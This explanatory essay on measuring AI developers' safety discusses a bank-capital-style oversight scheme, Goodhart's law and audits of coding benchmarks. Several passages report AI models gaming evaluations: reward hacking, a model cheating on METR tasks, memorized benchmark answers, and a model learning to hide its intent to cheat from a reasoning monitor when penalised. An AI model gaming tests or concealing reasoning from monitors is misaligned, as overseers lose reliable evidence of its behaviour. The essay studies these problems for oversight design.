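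The bank rules may also be a poor model for regulating a whole industry. Kress and Zhang (2024) argue in *The Macroprudential Myth* that regulation since 2008 still mostly protects firms one at a time. They describe the countercyclical buffer and the surcharge for globally important banks as "almost macroprudential, but not quite." Adding up ECAR across developers has a similar weakness. The total for two developers is the same whether their models have nothing in common or share a flaw that one attacker could exploit in both.

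Another part of Mehta's scheme addresses this more directly. The coordinator would look for correlations, such as the same kind of attack working on two developers' models within one reporting period. It would also track what developers have in common, such as base models, training data, cloud providers and software tools. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal, since no single developer could see these patterns. Mehta admits that the necessary measurements don't exist yet, and that regulators needed decades of reporting by banks before they could measure the connections between them.

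### Where the comparison with banks fails

Mehta identifies four places where the comparison fails, the first of which is accounting. An auditor can check a bank's capital against its assets and debts, but no such equation constrains AI capability. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that technical ambiguities in how developers count even compute create loopholes. Mehta proposes standard tables for assigning A and R, modelled on the output floor. These would make evaluators more consistent, but the tables could still be wrong.

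There is also no market price that tracks the danger from an AI developer's models, whereas investors and lenders continually reassess a bank. This is a significant gap, because a measure using share prices did better than either regulatory ratio in Haldane and Madouros's sample of large banks.

Capability can also change within weeks or months, whereas credit cycles last years, so supervisors have less time for judgment. A central bank can act as lender of last resort in a crisis, but nobody has an equivalent tool for a misaligned AI system that has spread, so preventive measures have to work better than they do in banking.

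Another difference is that capital absorbs losses whatever caused them, even if the supervisor never foresaw the danger. Hours of testing absorb no losses, and network isolation limits damage only along the routes it blocks, so an AI supervisor has to anticipate much more about how the harm will happen.

Mehta also raises a harsher objection, that the scheme could give false assurance by looking more rigorous than it is. On this view, the measures are estimates built on other estimates, AI may change too fast for supervisors, and the proposed host agency currently has little wish to enforce anything. He replies that he is borrowing the function of the bank rules, not their form, and that a pilot would calibrate the measures and could prove them wrong.

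That reply depends on what the pilot tests. The paper reports no experiments. Mehta's planned exercises would simulate events such as an insider's attempt to steal a model and record how quickly people sort the reports, whether they adopt the recommended protections, and how long an intruder goes unnoticed. The results could show that the reporting layer works, but not whether models with a high ECAR do more harm or whether 588 weighted hours are too few.

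To find that out, researchers would have to record the measures for many models and compare them with later incidents, much as Estrella and colleagues did with 628 bank failures. With so few developers, this could take years. Until then, an official could reasonably investigate a model because of a high ECAR, but a low one would be a weak reason to relax its controls.

### Rival proposals

Mehta's scheme seems to have attracted little published criticism. The conference listing for *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* includes the abstract but no reviews or comments. Several other proposals borrow from finance or other industries that manage rare disasters.

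In *Frontier AI lab misalignment risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, former investment bank trader Chatwell proposes requiring AI developers to hold money in reserve. He suggests reserves of 1% to 3% of token revenue (what customers pay to use a model) for specialised models with mostly verified outputs, 5% to 10% for audited general models, and 20% to 35% or more for highly capable models that nobody can verify. A developer with $10 billion in token revenue from a model in the last group would set aside at least $2 billion. This money could absorb losses, and auditors could check it. But the research model behind most of the July attack would have required no reserve, because internal models earn no token revenue.

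A commenter objected that banks hold capital because their lending creates direct financial risk, while people who worry about misalignment mostly fear deaths and lost livelihoods. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial harms matter more, but replied that policymakers can control money.

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a proposal for AI in financial markets that deals with correlation more directly than ECAR does. It recommends capital surcharges for highly correlated models, and an index that multiplies three estimated quantities, one of which reflects how similar firms' models are. Like ECAR, the index is a product, so one factor near zero would hide high values of the other two.

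In July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an oversight body rather than a formula. It would be based on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, support the general idea but compare industry funding to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 crisis. They want the body to have guaranteed access, including to internal models, and to certify developers' processes and continuous monitoring, since a model can change soon after a test.

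They also warn that a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies. Mehta worries more about the government, which could use the coordinator's reports for surveillance or to punish companies it dislikes. He would restrict by law what officials can do with the data, keep model weights and user data out of the reports, and have the coordinator's powers expire unless legislators renew them.

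Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, draws on nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure. He argues that developers underinvest in coordinated responses because each pays for its own preparation while the benefits spread across the industry. He proposes advance commitments, shared protocols and permanent coordination forums. These overlap with the reporting layer of Mehta's scheme, and that layer could help developers respond to an attack even if ECAR proved a poor measure of risk.

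## What happens to an indicator once developers are judged by it

Any indicator with consequences gives developers a reason to change the reading. Under Mehta's scheme, the developer of Model X would have to raise its alignment robustness score from 0.62 to 0.75. It could do this by making the model more reliable or by training it on tasks that resemble the test, and a supervisor who saw only the score couldn't tell which the developer had done.

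### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each picked the measure of money that had until then had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdown looked worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney that July that any regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography lists his paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law.

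In *Goodhart's law* (2018), which an unofficial blog reposted, Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" with no deeper analysis behind it. The oil shock of 1973–74 had also disturbed the economy. Some of the breakdown may have been chance, since a bank that picks the most stable of several relationships is partly picking one that happened to look stable. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

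*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law concerns real relationships that depend on the institutions of their time. The New York official's hacking score might have tracked danger well when developers had nothing to gain from a low score.

### Four ways to lose the connection

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

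*Regressional* Goodhart needs no reaction from anybody. Suppose a model's test score M is its true safety G plus independent random noise. Both have a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 unit. The expected safety of a model that scores m is

E(G | M = m) = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, the fraction is one half. If the official selects a model that scores 2 units above average, she should expect it to be only 1 unit safer than average, and there is about an 8% chance that it is less safe than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. The official can halve the score's distance above average. She can also average four independent tests, which cuts the noise variance to a quarter. A model whose average score is 2 units above the mean would then have an expected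 safety 1.6 units above the mean.

The correction depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect is weak when the noise is normally distributed. But if extreme noise is much more common than extreme values of the goal, a higher score can mean a worse result among the top scorers. Suppose a test measures safety exactly, except that 1% of models have seen the answers and gain 10 units. A model that scores 2 is almost certainly 2 units safer than average, but one that scores 10 has almost certainly seen the answers, so its expected safety is only average.

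*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Among models whose monitors raise between one and five alarms per thousand runs, fewer alarms may well mean better behaviour. But a model that triggers no alarms may be writing down too little of its reasoning for the monitor to judge. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate because the relationship can change abruptly.

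In *causal* Goodhart, the overseer's intervention breaks the connection between the indicator and the goal. Suppose careful companies report more near misses because their staff notice more problems, and these companies also fix more of the problems. If the official then requires twenty reports a month, careless companies will file twenty reports without becoming more careful. They don't have to lie, since they can always find twenty trivial events to report.

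*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from the overseer's. A developer could train ten versions of a model, test them all privately and submit the one with the best safety score. If the ten are equally safe and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 unit, the best score will be about 1.5 units above average by luck alone. Every figure in the developer's report could still be true. The official can remove this advantage by retesting the submitted version herself.

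### Effort moves to the measured tasks

A developer can also keep every indicator accurate while neglecting whatever the official doesn't measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in a 1991 paper on employment contracts. They considered a worker who divides effort between tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If pay depends on a measured task, and an hour of any task is equally tiring, the worker gains by moving hours to that task from the others. When the unmeasured work is essential, the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, even if she can measure the other work perfectly.

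Suppose a developer has 1,000 hours a month for ten equally important safety tasks, and the benefit from each task is the square root of the hours spent on it. With 100 hours each, every task yields 10, for a total of 100. If the official's five indicators cover five of the tasks and the developer moves all its hours to those, each gets 200 hours and yields about 14.1. All five indicators improve by 41%, but the total safety benefit falls by 29%, to about 71.

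Real developers have other reasons to do unmeasured work, such as lawsuits, reputation and their staff's own convictions. Some tasks also make others easier. Better logging, for example, helps with both code review and incident investigation, so rewarding one could encourage the other. Still, the result is a reason not to attach heavy consequences to a short list of indicators unless someone also inspects what the list leaves out. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested assigning easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers. At an AI company, this would mean that bonuses for staff who look for unfamiliar dangers shouldn't depend on the monthly figures.

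### What audits of coding benchmarks found

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, which has to pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI chose the problems in 2024 from 1,699 older ones, after three experts had reviewed each one. Developers soon treated the score as a standard measure of progress. Over six months, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the problems were responsible for this small gain.

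At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had often failed. In 35.5% of them, the tests enforced details that the task didn't require. One set of tests, for example, relied on a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after auditing that benchmark too.

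| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 | 731 in the public part |
| Best score reported in the audit | 80.9% | 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier |
| Problems that engineers reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| Faulty problems | 59.4% of those reviewed, or about 82 | 249 according to engineers, 200 according to AI agents and a researcher |
| Faulty share of the whole set | At least 16% | 34.1% or 27.4% |
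| Contamination | All three models tested had seen some problems or solutions | Some cases, but rarer and less serious |

*Contamination* means that a model saw test material during training. To look for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some problems. In one case, Google's model needed only the problem's ID number. OpenAI didn't report how many problems each model knew, so outsiders can't correct the scores for contamination.

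Faulty problems lower scores on SWE-bench Verified, while memorization raises them. If the other 418 problems are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case by using a memorized detail from the software's later release notes. A score near 80% could therefore look plausible even if it reflected both unfair failures and memorized answers.

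The Pro figures point to the same mixture. If 27.4% of tasks are faulty, a model that failed all of them could score at most 72.6%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 28% of the faulty ones. Some faulty tasks are too easy to pass because their tests check only part of the requested feature, but by either count there are too few of these to explain all the passes. The model probably also guessed or remembered some details that the descriptions left out.

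The badly written tests were in the benchmark from the start, so developers' efforts to raise their scores didn't cause them. The tests did little harm while models lacked the skill to solve most problems, and OpenAI says the benchmark gave a strong signal at first. The bad tests mattered once the best models could solve most of the sound problems, which is an example of extremal Goodhart.

### Optimising for a measure by accident

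An AI developer can optimise for a test without anyone deciding to, unlike a school that teaches to the test. Public test problems can enter the training data along with other text from the internet. A team may also try twenty training methods and keep the one whose model scores best, which selects for high scores on that test even if the model was never trained on its problems.

Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In 2016, OpenAI researchers rewarded an agent in a boat-racing game for points, expecting it to finish the race. Instead, it learned to drive in circles, collecting bonuses and crashing into other boats. Other failures are harder to see. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a reward model, which scores answers during training, could learn to favour long answers because informative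 answers tend to be longer. Training against it would produce longer answers that are no better. In 2022, the researchers thought models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately. By 2026, METR was reporting three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks.

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that there is no intermediate step between an AI evaluation and the model's adaptation to it. This is slightly overstated, because taking a test doesn't normally change a model. The developer still has to train the model on related material or use the score to choose between versions. But this can happen without any employee intending to make the model fit the test, so an official who asks whether anyone gamed it may get an honest "no".

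The danger is greatest when a developer trains a model against a safety signal. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of every 1,000 runs and a monitor that reads its reasoning catches 80 of them. The developer penalises the model for each alarm, and alarms drop to 8. In half of the 72 cases that disappeared, the model has stopped cheating, and in the other half it still cheats but no longer writes about it:

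| Per 1,000 runs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 100 | 64 |
| Cheating the monitor catches | 80 | 8 |
| Cheating the monitor misses | 20 | 56 |

Cheating has fallen by 36% but alarms have fallen by 90%, and the monitor now catches only one case in eight. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed a similar change in a 2025 experiment. When they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating.

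A developer can keep one monitor for training and a different one for measurement. This doesn't help if the developer keeps retraining until the second monitor also flags nothing, because that makes the second monitor a target too. The official should ask which signals the developer used in training and how many versions it tested before the one it reported.

### Laws that rest on a proxy

Laws are usually harder to correct than benchmarks. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, collects cases where a legal rule relied on a proxy that stopped serving the rule's purpose. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Commercial computers improved so fast that the government raised the limit six times, to 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then, buyers could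 link ordinary computers into clusters more powerful than most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine would have worked. The government kept the measure until 2006.

Raising the limit could keep up with faster machines but not with a new way of combining them. Limits on training compute have a similar weakness, because they miss gains made after training. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* adds that such limits miss more of the dangerous models as training gets more efficient, and can also become too strict because cheaper computing brings more harmless models above the threshold.

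A company can also design its products around a legal threshold. After the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its leading chips to comply and sold the new versions there. The government waived the usual 30-day wait for its next rule, which took effect within a week of its announcement in October 2023. But by then Nvidia had had a year to sell the modified chips.

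### Making a measure harder to game

Gasser and colleagues recommend using several measures that constrain one another, without combining them into a single score. This works best when the easiest way to improve one measure worsens another. A model that refuses every request stops 100% of the harmful ones, so the official should also ask how many harmless requests it refuses. In the monitoring example, the share of planted cheating that the monitor catches would have fallen from 80% to about 12% as the alarms disappeared. Bank supervisors also use an unweighted leverage ratio alongside risk weights, which banks have a reason to keep low.

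But a developer may find a way to satisfy both measures without becoming safer, and the pair doesn't help with tasks that neither one covers. Adding measures also takes up the official's time, so she might do better with three pairs of opposing indicators than with six unrelated ones.

Undisclosed tests deal with contamination more directly. OpenAI now favours benchmarks whose tasks experts write privately, although it says this takes a lot of resources. An official could compare a model's scores on public problems with its scores on new private ones of the same kind. If the model solved 80% of the public problems but only 60% of the private ones, and earlier models had scored equally well on both sets, contamination would be a likely explanation.

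Even a private test loses value with use, because developers learn from each score they receive. Its owner therefore has to replace the tasks from time to time, which makes scores harder to compare. If the average score falls from 70% to 62% after a change of test, the models may be worse or the tasks harder. Running both tests on the same models would separate these explanations but would temporarily double the work. Secrecy also hides mistakes in the test. If nearly a third of a secret test's tasks were faulty, as in SWE-Bench Pro, outsiders could not notice. A model may also recognise that it is taking a test even if it has never seen the questions.

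Independent measurement prevents a developer from choosing which results to report, but it would not have been enough in the Volkswagen case, which Gasser and colleagues use as a warning. The company's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed the car's performance during it. An outside laboratory running the same test would have got the same misleading result, so testers also had to measure the cars in ordinary driving.

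Independent instruments matter as well as independent people. The Hubble telescope's main mirror passed its tests before launch, but the test instruments were badly calibrated and nobody made an effective independent check. The mirror's shape was off by just over two microns, and the first pictures were blurred. If a developer and an outside evaluator both use the same AI model to grade transcripts, they could agree and both be wrong.

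### Noticing when a measure has stopped working

Gasser and colleagues want every major evaluation framework to expire unless someone shows that it still works. An expiry date would have forced the US government to reconsider its limit on single computers. But no fixed period suits every indicator. A two-year term would have been far too long for SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose by 57 percentage points in eight months. An official could instead require a review when the best score passes a set level, with a date as a fallback.

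Expiry can also give developers a reason to delay. If a requirement lapses when nobody completes the review, a developer that dislikes it can get rid of it by slowing the review. A law could avoid this by keeping the old requirement in force until a replacement is ready, but officials would then have less reason to hurry. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, existing reviews of US regulations are often ineffective because agencies treat them as formalities.

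A useful review must check whether an indicator still measures what it is meant to measure. Gasser and colleagues suggest several warning signs, including a sudden rise to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best systems, contamination, and test results that improve while real-world results don't. Shrinking differences matter partly because they can be too small to distinguish from chance. On a 500-problem test, a score of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 percentage points either way, so if the five best models all score between 78% and 82%, their ranking may be mostly chance.

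These signs show only that something may be wrong. To find out, the official needs a more direct measure on a small sample, such as experts' judgments of whether the code really works. This takes a lot of work. The audit of SWE-bench Verified required at least 828 individual reviews for 138 problems. AI agents can now do some of the reviewing, and in the Pro audit they were more cautious than engineers about calling a task faulty.

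Gasser and colleagues also want institutions to question the assumptions behind a failed measure, a practice the management theorist Chris Argyris called *double loop learning*. Otherwise, a new test can have the same flaw as the old one. Both SWE-bench Verified and its recommended replacement took their tests from real software projects, where programmers had written each test to check one particular change. Such tests often reject other correct solutions. OpenAI has since called for benchmarks that experienced programmers design specifically for testing models.

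### The case for stable, public measures

Changing a measure makes it harder to test, because the new figures may not be comparable with the old ones. Researchers could test whether capital ratios predict bank failures only because banks had reported similar figures for years. If the New York official replaced her indicators every year, she might never have enough data to learn which ones worked. The banking record also casts doubt on Gasser and colleagues' claim that a measure under enough pressure will inevitably decay. Banks had strong reasons to manage their capital ratios, yet the ratios still identified most of the banks that failed within a year.

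Companies also need to know what the law requires. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* compares a speed limit of 55 miles per hour with an instruction to drive safely. Some people drive safely at 60 and dangerously at 50, but drivers can follow the limit and police can enforce it. A developer that fails a secret test can't easily plan to pass it next time or show a court that the test was wrong. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to notice if the supervisor favoured one company. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the common view that rapid technological change requires equally rapid lawmaking is often wrong.

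An indicator can become less informative because it has worked. If every developer improved its safeguards until they really stopped 99% of harmful requests, the indicator would no longer distinguish between developers, but all of them would be safer. Manheim and Garrabrant make a similar point about teaching pupils general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests may become less closely related, but this doesn't mean the pupils are worse off.

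Goodhart gave a reason not to give the supervisor sole control over changes to indicators. Authorities that set a target want to show they met it, so they may tolerate manipulation or adjust their own behaviour to claim success. An official with full discretion over her indicators could quietly drop one that made her office look bad.

The official can resolve part of this conflict by separating the rule from the test questions. She could publish the hazard being tested for, the scoring method, the threshold and the test's error rate, and change them only after giving notice. She would keep the tasks secret while they were in use and publish them once they were replaced, so that outsiders could look for faults. Developers would know what they had to achieve, and the public could check past decisions. However, the official would have to keep paying for new tasks, and a developer that failed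 because of a faulty task might be unable to prove it until that task was replaced.
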